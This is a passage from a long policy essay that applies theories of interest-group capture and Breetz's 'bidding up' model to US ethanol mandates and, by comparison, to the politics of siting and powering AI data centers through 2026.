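- Politicians need votes and money, and they supply policies to the groups that provide them.

If all four hold, policy will drift toward organized interests even when the public loses more in total than those interests gain.

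### Where the argument comes from

Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups organize more easily than large ones. Suppose a policy is worth $100 million to ten equal companies, and a lobbying campaign costs $1 million. Each company stands to gain $10 million, so any one of them would pay for the campaign alone. If the policy costs 10 million households $10 each, together they lose as much as the companies gain, and they could fund an opposing campaign for ten cents apiece. But if the others pay, a household benefits even if it contributes nothing, so most will contribute nothing. Olson concluded that large groups organize mainly when they can compel members to contribute or offer them benefits that nonmembers don't get.

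George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), treated regulation as something industries acquire. A government can hand out money, keep new competitors out and hamper substitute products, and an industry offers votes and campaign resources in return. In one test, he examined state limits on truck weights in the 1930s and found that they were looser where more farmers owned trucks and where trucks threatened the railroads less.

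If industries could simply buy regulation, they would get everything they asked for. Sam Peltzman explained why they don't in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). A politician who raises a regulated price gains support from producers and loses it among consumers, and will stop where the two balance:

support gained from producers per extra cent = support lost from consumers per extra cent

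A politician can raise the price further when consumers barely notice the increase. If they start to notice, the industry gets less.

Gary Becker's *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983) gave a larger role to the people who pay for a transfer. They usually lose more than the recipients gain, because people change what they buy or make to avoid paying. The difference is waste, and it grows faster than the transfer, which gives the payers more and more reason to fight back. Becker expected this pressure to limit transfers and to favor less wasteful ways of making them.

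Bruce Yandle, then at the Federal Trade Commission, offered an explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) for why policies that benefit organized interests sound public-spirited. Baptists want a ban on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers want one because it closes their legal competitors for the day. A politician who supports the ban can satisfy both groups while citing only the Baptists' reasons. Supporters of ethanol likewise cited energy independence and the climate, while corn growers stood to gain financially.

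### What ethanol is worth to a household, a distillery and a farmer

Gerveni and colleagues put the value of 13 years of RINs at $201 billion, which is about $15.5 billion a year, or $119 for each of roughly 130 million US households. Much of that money returned to drivers, however, and RINs raised the price of E10 by only about a cent a gallon on average. Americans buy 138 billion gallons of gasoline a year, so a cent a gallon comes to $1.4 billion, or about $11 a household. This leaves out the higher price of diesel, which raises the cost of freight. For most people, the time needed to learn what a RIN is would be worth more than the $11 a year they could save by getting the program repealed.

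A single producer has far more at stake. Industry figures quoted in *The Political Economy of State Government Subsidy Adoption* (Skidmore, Cotti and Alm, 2011) imply that the average US ethanol distillery in 2010, including those under construction, could make about 70 million gallons a year. A policy that raises the price of ethanol by one cent a gallon would earn a plant of that size an extra $700,000 a year. A ten-cent rise would bring in $7 million, enough to pay for a good deal of lobbying.

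A farmer's stake is harder to calculate because economists disagree widely about how much the mandate raises corn prices. If corn would sell for $4 a bushel without the mandate, a farm with 1,000 acres yielding 180 bushels an acre would have a crop worth $720,000. If the 2007 expansion raised the price by 30 percent, as Lark and colleagues estimate, the farm gains $216,000 a year. Taheripour and colleagues' estimate implies a gain of $800 to $4,000. Even $800 is many times what a household loses on gasoline, but a farmer would be unlikely to organize a campaign for it.

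### Why states subsidized ethanol

The states offer a better test than Washington, because there are fifty of them and they acted at different times. Skidmore and colleagues searched state statutes for the date on which each state adopted its first subsidy or tax credit for ethanol between 1984 and 2007. They analyzed the dates with a Cox proportional hazard model, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive:

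H(t | X) = H0(t) × exp(β1X1 + β2X2 + … + βkXk)

H is the likelihood that a state without a subsidy adopts one in year t. H0 is the likelihood for a state where every X is zero, and it can vary freely from year to year. The X's are characteristics of the state, such as its corn harvest, corn price, income and ruling party. Each β measures how strongly one of them matters. If exp(β) is 2, a one-unit increase in that characteristic doubles the likelihood of adoption.

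States that grew more corn were more likely to adopt a subsidy, and so were states where corn was cheap. Skidmore and colleagues measured organization by whether a state had an affiliate of the National Corn Growers Association. Affiliation raised the likelihood of adoption by 257 percent when it replaced the corn price in their model. They then tried how long a state had had a "check-off," a compulsory levy on corn that pays for promotion and, by their account, lobbying. Olson thought a large group would need a compulsory levy of this kind, and states that had had one for longer were indeed more likely to adopt a subsidy.

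The result for organization weakened once the model included the corn price, affiliation and the check-off. The price of corn became a primary factor, along with corn production and the price of gasoline. Growers were also more likely to affiliate with the association when corn was cheap. Skidmore and colleagues infer that low prices drive farmers to the association, which then obtains the subsidy. This is plausible, and if it is right, a model that controls for price will understate the lobby's effect. But the model cannot distinguish this explanation from the possibility that legislators helped struggling farmers without being lobbied, which would be closer to the political scientist Hanna Breetz's account of federal fuel policy.

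Two smaller results are relevant to data centers. Democratic control made a subsidy more likely only in states that grew a lot of corn, which suggests local interests mattered more than party doctrine. Subsidies in neighboring states had no significant effect, so there is little sign here that states copied or outbid each other.

### A cheaper climate policy with fewer big winners

Congress had a less expensive way to cut emissions from transport. In *Some Inconvenient Truths About Climate Change Policy*, Holland, Hughes and colleagues (2013) asked why it chose biofuels instead. They simulated the US fuel market in 2022 under four policies: the RFS, direct ethanol subsidies, a low-carbon fuel standard like California's, and cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. They modeled the best sites for ethanol plants and calculated gains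 and losses for each county. In the simulation, cap and trade cut emissions at an average cost of $20 a metric ton, compared with $50 to $80 for the other three policies.

The policies also differed in who gained:

| Simulated yearly effect | RFS | Cap and trade |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | loses $34 | loses $11 |
| Average county, per resident | gains $160 | gains $3 |
| Share of counties that gain | 43% | 24% |
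| Gain per resident in the top 5% of counties | over $1,100 | over $70 |

The average county can gain while the average person loses because the winning counties, mostly in the Midwest, have few residents. Under the Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS), consumers lose $27 billion a year and fuel producers gain about $20 billion. This closely matches the pattern Olson's argument requires.

Holland and colleagues then examined whether these gains influenced Congress. In June 2009 the House passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have created a national cap-and-trade system, by 219 votes to 212. The bill would also have counted emissions from land conversion against ethanol, which threatened to exclude much of the industry from the RFS. Before the vote, Agriculture Committee chair Collin Peterson won a five-year delay of that provision, but some farm-state members still objected to the bill.

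Holland and colleagues compared members of the same party whose districts would gain equally from cap and trade. A member from the quarter of districts that gained most from the RFS was about 39 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill than one from the quarter that gained least. Over two years, opponents of the bill gave about $33,000 more to members whose districts gained most from the RFS and least from cap and trade than to members in the opposite position.

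Contributions explain only a small part of the votes. A fairly large difference in contributions (one standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale) was associated with a change of 3 percentage points in the likelihood of a yes vote. District gains still predicted votes after the researchers accounted for contributions, but the result for the biggest winners lost statistical significance when they added controls for carbon emissions, corn production and population density. Most of the two-year contribution period fell after the vote, so some of the money may have been a reward. The results were similar when the researchers looked only at the 60 days around the vote.

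Some of the winning counties in the simulation were to grow switchgrass or wood for cellulosic fuel, an industry that never developed, though nobody could have been sure of that in 2013. The simulation's estimates are therefore a better guide to what members of Congress might have expected than to what their districts received. The vote also does not prove capture. A representative who opposes a bill because it would hurt the district may be doing what voters want, with or without a lobbyist. Holland and colleagues list other reasons cap and trade might have failed, including that it raises fuel prices more and looks like a tax.

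### Farmers against refiners, 2025–26

Refiners oppose the biofuel lobby and are just as well organized. Since 2025, they have fought farm groups over exemptions for small refineries and over summer sales of E15.

In August 2025, EPA decided its backlog of exemption petitions, granting 63 full exemptions and 77 half exemptions (EPA 2025). The half exemptions were a policy choice, since the method in the Department of Energy's 2011 study would have given nothing to a refinery that showed only partial hardship. Biofuel producers wanted other refiners to make up the lost gallons. In September, EPA proposed reallocating either 50 or 100 percent of the exempted volumes for 2023 to 2025, and in March 2026 it settled on 70 percent.

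The dispute resumed on August 31, 2026, when EPA (2026) exempted 29 small refineries from 1.76 billion RINs for 2025, 770 million more than it had planned for. In October it proposed adding those 770 million to refiners' obligations, either split between 2026 and 2027 or all in 2027. Biofuel groups urged the agency to finish quickly, according to Biomass Magazine's *Biofuel stakeholders urge EPA to quickly finalize SRE reallocation rule*, and the comment period closed on December 4.

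AgriNews' *EPA proposes reallocation of SRE volumes* (2026) quotes both sides. The Fueling American Jobs Coalition, which opposes the reallocation on behalf of independent refiners, says the RFS already adds 30 to 40 cents to the price of a gallon, far more than Gerveni and colleagues estimate for E10. The coalition also says that ethanol blending held steady in 2018, when EPA granted exemptions without reallocating them. That is true, but Scott Irwin, an agricultural economist who co-wrote *The Biofuels Blueprint*, found that exemptions in those years sharply reduced demand for biomass-based diesel, though not for ethanol (*The E15 Bill*, 2026).

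If the statute defines the public interest, as Carpenter suggests it might, the exemptions could be a case of corrosive capture. Growth Energy, an ethanol trade group, argues in *Rebuild the Farm Economy with a Robust RFS* that Congress meant EPA to grant the exemptions sparingly. EPA says its decisions follow the Clean Air Act and court rulings. Anyone alleging capture would also have to explain why the agency relieved some refiners and then moved most of the burden to others, which looks more like Peltzman's politician dividing favors between two groups.

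The fight over E15 has split both parties. The Clean Air Act limits how readily summer gasoline may evaporate, because the vapor contributes to smog. The Act sets a looser limit for E10 than for E15, though EPA has waived the E15 limit in recent summers. On May 13, 2026, the House voted 218 to 203 for H.R. 1346, which would allow E15 to be sold all year. Western Ag Network's *E15 Bill Moves Forward Amid Refinery Opposition* (2026) reports that 122 Republicans and 95 Democrats voted in favor and 90 Republicans and 113 Democrats voted against, a division as much by region as by party.

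As a compromise, the bill would also change the exemptions starting in 2028. A refining company that processed fewer than 75,000 barrels a day in 2025 would automatically owe only a quarter of the usual RINs, and EPA could not reallocate the rest. But the limit, which now applies to each refinery, would apply to the whole company. In *More Beltway Mischief*, written for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Zycher (2026) calculates that 25 of the 38 refineries now eligible would no longer qualify. The bill would thus favor the smallest independent refiners over larger companies that own small plants.

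It also set soybean growers against corn growers. Refiners would blend ethanol into E10 anyway, so an exemption without reallocation mostly reduces demand for biomass-based diesel, which is made mainly from soybean oil. The American Soybean Association withdrew its support in the week of the vote, after FAPRI, a research institute at the University of Missouri, published estimates of the damage. Irwin saw a video of a farmer burning the association's magazine.

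Corn growers might not have gained either. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 1346, Nationwide Consumer and Fuel Retailer Choice Act of 2025* (2026) estimates that the bill would add $2.3 billion to federal deficits through 2036. The CBO expects E15 to raise corn prices modestly, but it also expects lower soybean demand to lead farmers to switch land to corn, which would reduce corn prices by more. If that forecast is right, the bill corn growers lobbied for would have lowered the price of their crop. FAPRI disagrees and expects corn prices to rise. Theories of organized interests usually assume that a group knows what benefits it, but it is not obvious that corn growers did.

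The bill then stalled in the Senate, where members from farm states and refining states disagreed. Heller (2026) reported in *Push for high-ethanol fuel hangs by a thread in the Senate* that Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa warned in June that the chance might be lost for good. John Boozman, who chairs the Senate Agriculture Committee, left E15 out of his draft farm bill that month, according to DTN's *Senate Ag Unveils Farm Bill, But No E15* (2026). By July 31 a new draft contained both year-round E15 and changes to the exemptions, according to Biomass Magazine's *Senate Farm Bill includes E15, SRE reforms* (2026).

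On December 6 the leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees released a negotiated farm bill. It would allow E15 all year but reportedly omits the exemption changes that small refiners had opposed, according to AgWired's *Farm Bill Compromise Includes E15* (2026). As of December 7 Congress had not passed it, and supporters hoped to attach it to a spending bill due that week.

If the legislation passes, corn growers will get E15, small refineries will keep their exemptions, and soybean growers will be spared automatic exemptions. Becker's theory predicts roughly this outcome when strong groups oppose each other. Ethanol has meanwhile lost some of its "Baptists," the groups that support a policy on moral grounds. *How The Farm Bill Might Affect E15 and What It Means* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the environmental group Earthjustice opposes year-round E15 because it expects additional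 corn to cause more pollution and habitat loss.

The gain may also be small. Only about 3 percent of gas stations sell E15, according to Zycher. Irwin told Edwards that many stations would need another underground tank and that upgrades could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars per station. Growth Energy says E15 sells for 30 cents a gallon less than regular gasoline. Zycher calculates that drivers need a discount of about 7 cents to offset E15's lower mileage, and expects competition to shrink the discount to that level.

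### The interests around compute

The groups that want data centers built have little else in common, and most of them have a reason to oppose one of the others.

| Group | What it gains | What it wants from officials | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned utilities | A larger rate base | Approval to build lines, substations and plants | With customers who generate their own power |
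| Cloud and AI companies | Computing capacity sooner and at lower cost | Fast connection, low rates, tax exemptions | With utilities over rates and financial security |
| Turbine makers | Orders from sites that cannot wait for the grid | Air permits for on-site gas plants | With anyone who would speed up grid connections |
| Builders and construction unions | Contracts and jobs until the site is finished | Permits and, for unions, rules on pay and hiring | With each other over labor terms |
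| Counties | Property tax revenue | Control of zoning and a share of the taxes | With states that waive local taxes |

Utilities have the longest experience in state politics. In Virginia, the country's largest data center market, Dominion Energy spent $650,000 backing a candidate for attorney general, according to *Corporate Power*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. The attorney general is supposed to protect ratepayers from utilities. The spending is good evidence that Dominion wanted influence over the office, but it doesn't show that the money changed any decision.

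State law determines how much of this spending is allowed. Twenty-three states prohibit corporate contributions to political campaigns. In five states, including Virginia, corporations can give unlimited amounts to candidates who meet certain conditions. Seven states set no limit on contributions from political action committees, which pool donations. The AI Now Institute also argues that legislators regulate data centers less because they fear companies will spend against them at the next election. If so, a company could gain influence without spending anything, and campaign records would not show it.

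Federal lobbying reports do not show how much Amazon and Microsoft spend to influence where data centers go or who pays for the power. A company that employs its own lobbyists reports one total each quarter and lists the issues they worked on, but does not break down the total by issue. Both companies also lobby on taxes, antitrust, privacy and government contracts.

Shared ownership may align the interests of some of these groups. Minnesota regulators approved the $6.2 billion sale of Allete, which owns the utility Minnesota Power, to a BlackRock subsidiary and Canada's public pension investor. Blackstone, which owns the data center operator QTS, has applied to buy the parent company of Texas-New Mexico Power. An investor that owns both a utility and its largest customers might care less about which of them earns the profit and more about how much other ratepayers pay.

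### How far the argument carries over to compute

The gains are concentrated. Typical tax incentives are worth $338 million to a 100-megawatt data center, which in a state with 3 million households comes to about $113 per household, spread over many years. Households lose that much only if the company would have built there anyway. Even so, the company has a strong reason to lobby the state government, and no single household has much reason to lobby against it.

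The ethanol comparison is weakest on the demand side, because no law requires anyone to buy compute. A biodiesel producer can in effect demand new customers from the government by asking EPA to raise the volume it mandates, but a cloud company cannot do the same if customers stop paying for AI.

Electricity does have captive buyers, however, because most households depend on a monopoly to deliver it. If a utility builds a substation for a data center that never opens, the commission may let it recover the cost from its other customers. The closest counterpart to the biofuel mandate is therefore the utility's rate base. Utilities have more to gain from influencing its size than cloud companies, which mainly want power soon and may be willing to pay extra for it.

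Voters can also see what they pay for electricity because they get a monthly bill, whereas the cost of a RIN is hidden in the price of fuel. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that residential rates at investor-owned utilities rose 49 percent more than inflation over three years, while rates at publicly owned utilities rose 44 percent less than inflation. The estimate dates from January 2025, before much of the present buildout, and is weak evidence about the part data centers played, but it helps explain why bills have become a political issue. In Peltzman's model, favors to industry lose a politician more support when customers notice their bills, and organized local opposition suggests that many do.

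An electricity bill shows customers the total they owe, but it doesn't separate the cost of serving data centers from the cost of storm repairs or natural gas. Contracts that would help customers tell these costs apart exist, but utilities often keep them confidential. Customers may therefore blame data centers for too much or too little of their bill, and politicians can exploit either mistake.

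Ratepayers are also better represented than Olson's argument implies. Many states have a public advocate who appears in rate cases, and factories hire their own lawyers because they too would pay for a utility's overbuilding. Twenty states have authorized programs to compensate members of the public or nonprofit groups for taking part. California's program had awarded over $3 million to 14 participants as of 2025. This is small compared with the budget of a large utility, which can usually recover its legal costs from ratepayers, but it is more than unorganized households would have if Olson's argument fully held.

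The idea of political exchange is harder to apply to companies that are wealthy and mobile. Corn growers cannot move their farms, so they have to change policy where they are, whereas a data center developer can compare several states and ask each for an offer. Skidmore and colleagues found no sign that states adopted ethanol subsidies because their neighbors had, but distilleries tend to stay near the corn, so the finding may not extend to data centers. A governor who fears losing a $10 billion project may offer a tax exemption before any lobbyist asks for one, and may be popular for doing so.

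## The view that politicians act first and interests follow

A governor who offers a tax exemption before any lobbyist asks for one has a political reason to act, whatever the industry wants. The political scientist Hanna Breetz thinks national politicians have made energy policy in much the same way. *Fueled by Crisis* (Breetz, 2013) studied three enormous US alternative-fuel programs proposed between 1975 and 2007 and found that no major lobby had been asking for anything on that scale.

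In this account, public alarm about energy comes first. Congress responds with fairly modest bills. The president then proposes something five to ten times larger, which White House staff have drafted quickly and without much knowledge of fuel technology. If the alarm lasts, Congress matches or exceeds the president's proposal, because legislators who resist it risk looking idle in a crisis. Breetz calls this competition "bidding up."

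Interest groups get involved late, in a stage called "signing on." They bargain over definitions, exemptions and side programs, and often end up endorsing a bill they did not want. They can change much of what the law does, but rarely its headline number.

Breetz built the model from these three programs, so they cannot be an independent test of it, but they show what kind of evidence it is based on.

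### Synthetic fuels in the 1970s

President Gerald Ford proposed the first program in 1975, a $100 billion corporation to finance energy projects, especially synthetic fuels made from coal or oil shale. The idea came from the staff of Vice President Nelson Rockefeller. Alan Greenspan, then Ford's chief economist, called it "inappropriate" but conceded its political appeal. By the time Ford announced it, the panic over the 1973 oil shock had faded, and Congress never passed it. Breetz takes this as a sign that a president's proposal fails unless the crisis lasts.

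The second came after the Iranian revolution cut oil exports. In the early summer of 1979, proposals in Congress for synthetic fuels grew from $2 billion to $3 billion and then $5 billion. In July President Jimmy Carter asked for $88 billion, though 14 months earlier he had written on a memo that there was "no need for increases now" in a far smaller synthetic fuels budget. Congress passed an $88 billion program in 1980 but authorized only the first $20 billion.

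The coal industry's own papers suggest that it was not behind the synthetic fuels program, although it looked like the obvious winner and many people have assumed it was responsible. In June 1979 the staff of the National Coal Association wrote in a confidential review that the bills in Congress might do little to bring synthetic fuels to market. In September the association's president told the Senate Energy Committee that the industry strongly opposed letting the government own plants. The final law still allowed up to three government-owned plants. Oil companies and environmental groups also fought the program and lost.

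This is the best-documented of the three cases. The memos and letters date from the time, and some of the people who wrote them did not expect the public to read them. Even a lobby that hides its influence has little reason to write confidential memos against a program it wants.

### How 35 billion gallons became 36 billion

The RFS began in 2005 as an ordinary bargain among interest groups. Several states had banned MTBE, a gasoline additive that was leaking into drinking water. Corn growers wanted a biofuel mandate, and environmental groups wanted MTBE gone. After years of talks, refiners accepted the mandate in return for the repeal of a rule on gasoline's oxygen content. Rising gasoline prices helped the bill pass, but Breetz doesn't claim that politicians started it.

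The expansion two years later is harder to explain as a bargain. The 2005 law required 7.5 billion gallons by 2012, and the industry was about to exceed that amount without help. In January 2007 President George W. Bush asked for 35 billion gallons of alternative fuel by 2017.

A small group in the White House and the Treasury devised the plan. Benjamin Ho, an economist who had just finished a doctorate, thought that a gasoline tax was the best way to reduce oil use but knew that the White House would not accept one. Ho therefore proposed a mandate with a "safety valve" that let refiners pay $1 a gallon instead of buying alternative fuel. If refiners had bought none, they would have paid $35 billion. Spread over a projected 175 billion gallons of gasoline, that is 20 cents a gallon, about the same as the existing federal gasoline tax. The safety valve meant that it mattered little whether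 anyone could make the required 35 billion gallons.

Participants gave Breetz four explanations of where the number came from. Some said experts had helped set an ambitious target, and others thought someone had picked a bold round figure. Neel Kashkari of the Treasury recalled working backward from a doubling of the gasoline tax, and early drafts suggest that officials started from an even larger ethanol goal and cut it. None of these accounts involves an industry request.

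Congress then rewrote the plan:

| | Bush's proposal | Senate energy committee's bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline volume | 35 billion gallons by 2017 | 36 billion gallons by 2022 | 36 billion gallons by 2022 |
| Eligible fuels | Any alternative to petroleum fuel | Biofuels | Biofuels |
| Volume reserved for advanced fuels | None | 21 billion gallons | 21 billion gallons, of which 16 billion cellulosic |
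| If the fuel does not appear | Refiners pay $1 a gallon | No provision | EPA can waive volumes |

A Senate aide explained the committee's figure to Breetz by saying, "Our goal cannot be lower than the President's." Aides and lobbyists thought the committee would otherwise have chosen a goal of 20-something to 30 billion gallons. The 15 billion for corn ethanol came from a National Corn Growers Association planning exercise that was not meant as a forecast, and the 21 billion was the remainder.

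Partly for show, Congress set a higher headline target than Bush had proposed, but it gave the industry five more years to reach it. The committee's schedule required only 21 billion gallons in 2017, 40 percent less than Bush had wanted for that year.

Breetz's best evidence that the lobbies followed is what they requested at the time. As late as April 2007, when senators asked ethanol and farm witnesses which policy change they most wanted, none asked for a larger mandate. They named a higher limit on ethanol in gasoline and a permanent tax credit. In March the head of the Renewable Fuels Association had suggested that a big increase in the mandate might be unnecessary. The association came to support one in midsummer, when it realized its members had built too many distilleries. Environmental groups opposed the Senate bill in May and accepted the final one after winning limits on lifecycle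 emissions.

### Weak points in the 2007 case

Some evidence in Breetz's own study weighs against this view. Staff on the Senate energy committee were already considering a larger mandate in fall 2006, and one ethanol lobbyist called Bush's plan "completely irrelevant." The White House staff Breetz interviewed were mostly unaware of the committee's work. A bigger RFS might therefore have come without Bush, although probably not one of 36 billion gallons.

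There was also less of a crisis than the model seems to require. Gasoline prices fell in the autumn of 2006, while officials were writing the plan, and one economist involved said it "didn't feel like a crisis." High oil prices and the war in Iraq had kept energy on the agenda, but the situation was much less severe than the gas shortages of 1979.

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist with money in cellulosic ethanol, was involved early. He was well known at the White House and close to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. He told senators that the country could make 39 billion gallons of cellulosic ethanol a year by 2017 and 139 billion by 2027. The forecast was assumed acreage multiplied by assumed yields, and it left out cost. Other companies felt obliged to sound nearly as confident. A consultant to one of them later drafted the waiver that let EPA reduce the cellulosic requirement, in case the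 promises failed.

Most of the 2007 account also rests on interviews, many of them anonymous, because the Bush administration's papers were still closed. Former officials have a reason to describe a policy as their own idea. The testimony from the spring of 2007 doesn't have this problem, and it supports Breetz's main point that the ethanol industry was not campaigning for a mandate of this size before Bush proposed one.

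### Wind, solar and electric cars

The model may apply only to crash programs. In *Politics in the U.S. energy transition*, Stokes and Breetz (2018) followed eight state and federal policies over about 25 years, two each for wind, solar, biofuels and electric vehicles. They found four common patterns. Officials and established industries misjudged the new technology. Small provisions became law as part of large bills on other matters. Governments then extended these provisions a little at a time, and opposition grew once the technology began to threaten older businesses.

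The federal tax credit for wind power illustrates the second pattern. Congress created it in 1992, in an energy bill that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The White House had removed a similar credit from its own plan. Lobbyists focused on oil drilling in Alaska and fuel economy standards, and the wind credit passed with little debate.

In other cases the advocates clearly came first. Solar supporters in California wanted utilities to credit households at the full retail price for the power their panels sent to the grid. One of them, Tom Starrs, set out the idea in a 1994 paper, and the group found a state senator to sponsor a bill. They limited the program to 0.1 percent of each utility's peak demand so the utilities' losses would look trivial. Two of the three big utilities objected, but they were busy with the much larger fight over deregulation, and the bill passed easily in 1995.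 Nebraska farmers were also lobbying Congress for ethanol by 1976, two years before it granted the first ethanol tax exemption.

These cases suggest that a crisis, or a president who wants to respond to one, prompts a large bill, and small groups that already have a proposal attach it to the bill while everyone else is arguing about bigger issues. But Stokes and Breetz chose technologies that had grown quickly, so their study can't show how often such groups tried and failed.

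### Brazil, Europe and Sweden

What politicians support should depend on the crisis if they act first, and on the country's existing industries if interests steer them. Other countries' biofuel programs allow a rough comparison.

Brazil turned to ethanol after the oil shock of 1973. By then a state institute had set sugar prices and production quotas for 40 years, and the world sugar price had just collapsed. *Political Shaping of Transitions to Biofuels in Europe, Brazil and the USA* (Harvey and McMeekin, 2010) describes how the military government required a 20 percent ethanol blend and made the national oil company, Petrobras, buy the ethanol at a fixed price. Petrobras had resisted at first. After the second oil shock the government promoted cars that ran on ethanol alone, and by the early 1980s these made up 80 percent of new car sales. The oil shocks and the government's authority explain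 when and how fast Brazil made the change, but it chose ethanol from sugar because it had a large sugar industry in trouble.

European governments acted mainly to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and they relied largely on biodiesel from European rapeseed. Their motive differed from Brazil's, but they too ended up with a fuel that domestic farmers could supply.

Sweden turned to ethanol cars at a time when it had no oil crisis. Björnemalm and Sandström (2022), in *Interest groups and the failure of transformative innovation policy*, trace the policy to a 2003 European Union directive that set goals for biofuel use. A government inquiry concluded that only ethanol could meet the first goal in time. From 2006 the "Pump Law" required larger gas stations to sell a renewable fuel, and buyers of ethanol cars got a rebate and an exemption from Stockholm's congestion charge. Sales of these cars rose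 by 66 percent in 2008, then fell by 32 percent the next year as engine trouble and doubts about the environmental benefit spread.

Leaders of Sweden's Centre Party, which has close ties to farmers, had introduced motions in favor of ethanol since the early 1980s, long before the directive. Volvo, Saab and Ford also did well, as their combined share of the green car market rose from 12 percent in 2005 to 75 percent in 2008. The government excluded electricity from the Pump Law after groups representing competing fuels pointed out that the draft would have allowed it. That looks like capture, but officials also had a practical reason, since a station could otherwise have complied by installing a few power outlets when hardly anyone owned an electric car.

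In all three places, an outside event or political goal determined when the government acted, and an established domestic industry largely determined which fuel the government backed. But having an established industry did not always secure support for its fuel. In May 2007, US senators from coal states tried to add a 21-billion-gallon mandate for liquid fuel from coal and lost in committee by one vote.

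### The reply from theorists of capture

Someone who thinks interests steer policy can accept most of Breetz's history and still reject the conclusion, because an industry may have enough influence that it doesn't need to lobby. Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that officials look after business without being asked, because jobs and investment depend on it and voters punish politicians when they disappear. By 2007 the ethanol industry had distilleries across the Midwest, a mandate already in law and senators in both parties who would defend it. Bush's plan was open to any fuel, but an Energy Department official told the Senate that ethanol would probably supply the overwhelming majority of the fuel.

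If lobbying proves influence and the absence of lobbying proves even greater influence, as this reply implies, neither can count against the theory. The theory can be tested only where an industry and the politicians who favor it want different things. The coal industry opposed government-owned plants in 1979, and Congress authorized them. Ethanol producers' top priority in 2007 was a higher blending limit, and they did not get it. Both outcomes support Breetz's view. One outcome that supports the theory of industry influence is the Senate committee's removal of the $1 safety valve at the oil industry's request, though many senators disliked the valve anyway.

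Dated drafts would help too. If a company's proposal contains a provision months before the government's does, the company probably had some influence. If officials write the first draft while companies are still asking for something else, the companies probably did not influence it. So far the record suggests that politicians chose the size of the 2007 mandate and that interests did more to shape its exceptions.

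### China as the reason for speed

American politicians now defend building data centers quickly on national security grounds, much as they once defended synthetic fuels. They argue that advanced AI will bring military and economic power, and that developing it takes enormous amounts of computing. That computing needs electricity, and China builds power plants much faster than the United States does. A country that makes its AI companies wait years for a grid connection could therefore lose its lead, or the companies could build in countries where their systems are easier to steal.

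The industry supplied some of the numbers. OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States. The comparison exaggerates China's advantage. More than four-fifths of China's addition was wind and solar, which generate power only part of the time, and most of the new power serves factories and homes. China also has trouble getting the best chips, and the United States already has most of the world's advanced AI clusters. Electricity could still become a tighter limit than chips for American companies. But politicians seldom distinguish clusters that train leading models from ordinary data centers, although the security argument is much stronger for the training clusters.

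The order of events fits Breetz's model only in part. In September 2024 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, along with executives from Google and Microsoft, met White House officials to discuss power for data centers, and the White House announced a task force the same day. In November OpenAI proposed special zones where states would speed up permits in return for new computing capacity. The first executive order on data center sites came two months later. Unlike the ethanol producers of 2007, these companies asked for help before the president acted. The alarm was also mostly among officials, executives and security experts, rather than a public demanding data centers.

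Politicians did compete once the race with China became the accepted reason to hurry. In January 2025, on his second day back in office, President Donald Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. He offered to use emergency powers to help. In May the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race." In July Trump joined Senator Dave McCormick at a summit in Pittsburgh, where companies announced more than $90 billion of investment in energy and AI. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, also attended, and had announced a $20 billion Amazon project the month before.

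Appeals to competition with China did not always succeed. That spring the House voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, partly because supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow the country down. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Governors were happy to compete for data centers, but they did not want to give up their own powers to help the country in its race with China.

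### Two executive orders on data center sites

President Joe Biden signed the first order on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. It required the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three sites on federal land and lease them to companies for frontier AI data centers. Construction was to begin by the start of 2026, and the sites were to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

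In effect, the government was trading land and faster permits for some control over how companies built. Companies had to pay the full cost of building and running the sites, so that other electricity customers did not. They also had to bring enough new clean power to cover what they used, meet labor standards, protect their facilities against theft and sabotage, and help the government assess the security risks of the models they developed there.

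Trump left this order in force for six months. On July 23, 2025 he revoked it and signed another, which applies to data centers that need more than 100 megawatts for AI and to the power plants and lines that serve them. The new order told agencies to shorten environmental reviews, offer federal land, and prepare loans, grants and tax incentives for qualifying projects. It named gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal as energy sources, and it dropped Biden's conditions on clean power and labor. Three months later the energy secretary directed FERC to consider new rules for connecting large loads.

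Trump bid up Biden's offer mainly by loosening its terms rather than by raising the number, much as Congress dropped the safety valve from Bush's mandate. Although the companies gained from looser terms, the change to the clean power condition probably owes more to Trump's politics than to industry lobbying. He had campaigned for fossil fuels and against wind power, while several of the largest cloud companies had clean energy targets of their own.

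### What federal land can offer

The Energy Department began looking for sites before the second order. In April 2025 it listed 16 possible locations and kept Biden's goal of having data centers running by the end of 2027. In July it chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All four have a long history of nuclear work, plenty of land, existing power lines and neighbors used to large federal projects.

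A federal site may spare a developer a fight over county zoning, but the lease itself can require a federal environmental review that a private site would avoid. The developer also still needs chips, customers, and turbines or a grid connection, none of which comes with the land. A president can announce a site in an afternoon, much as Bush announced his 35-billion-gallon fuel target, and benefit politically years before anyone knows whether it worked. A better measure of success is how many megawatts are running on these sites at the end of 2027, the deadline that both administrations set.

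## The view that obstruction is the greater danger

Most data centers need the consent of a city or county, and by late 2026 hundreds of local governments had withheld it, usually temporarily. Some people think these refusals harm the public more than the favors an industry obtains. They include writers at free-market institutes, much of the data center industry and people who want democracies to lead in AI.

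### The case for building

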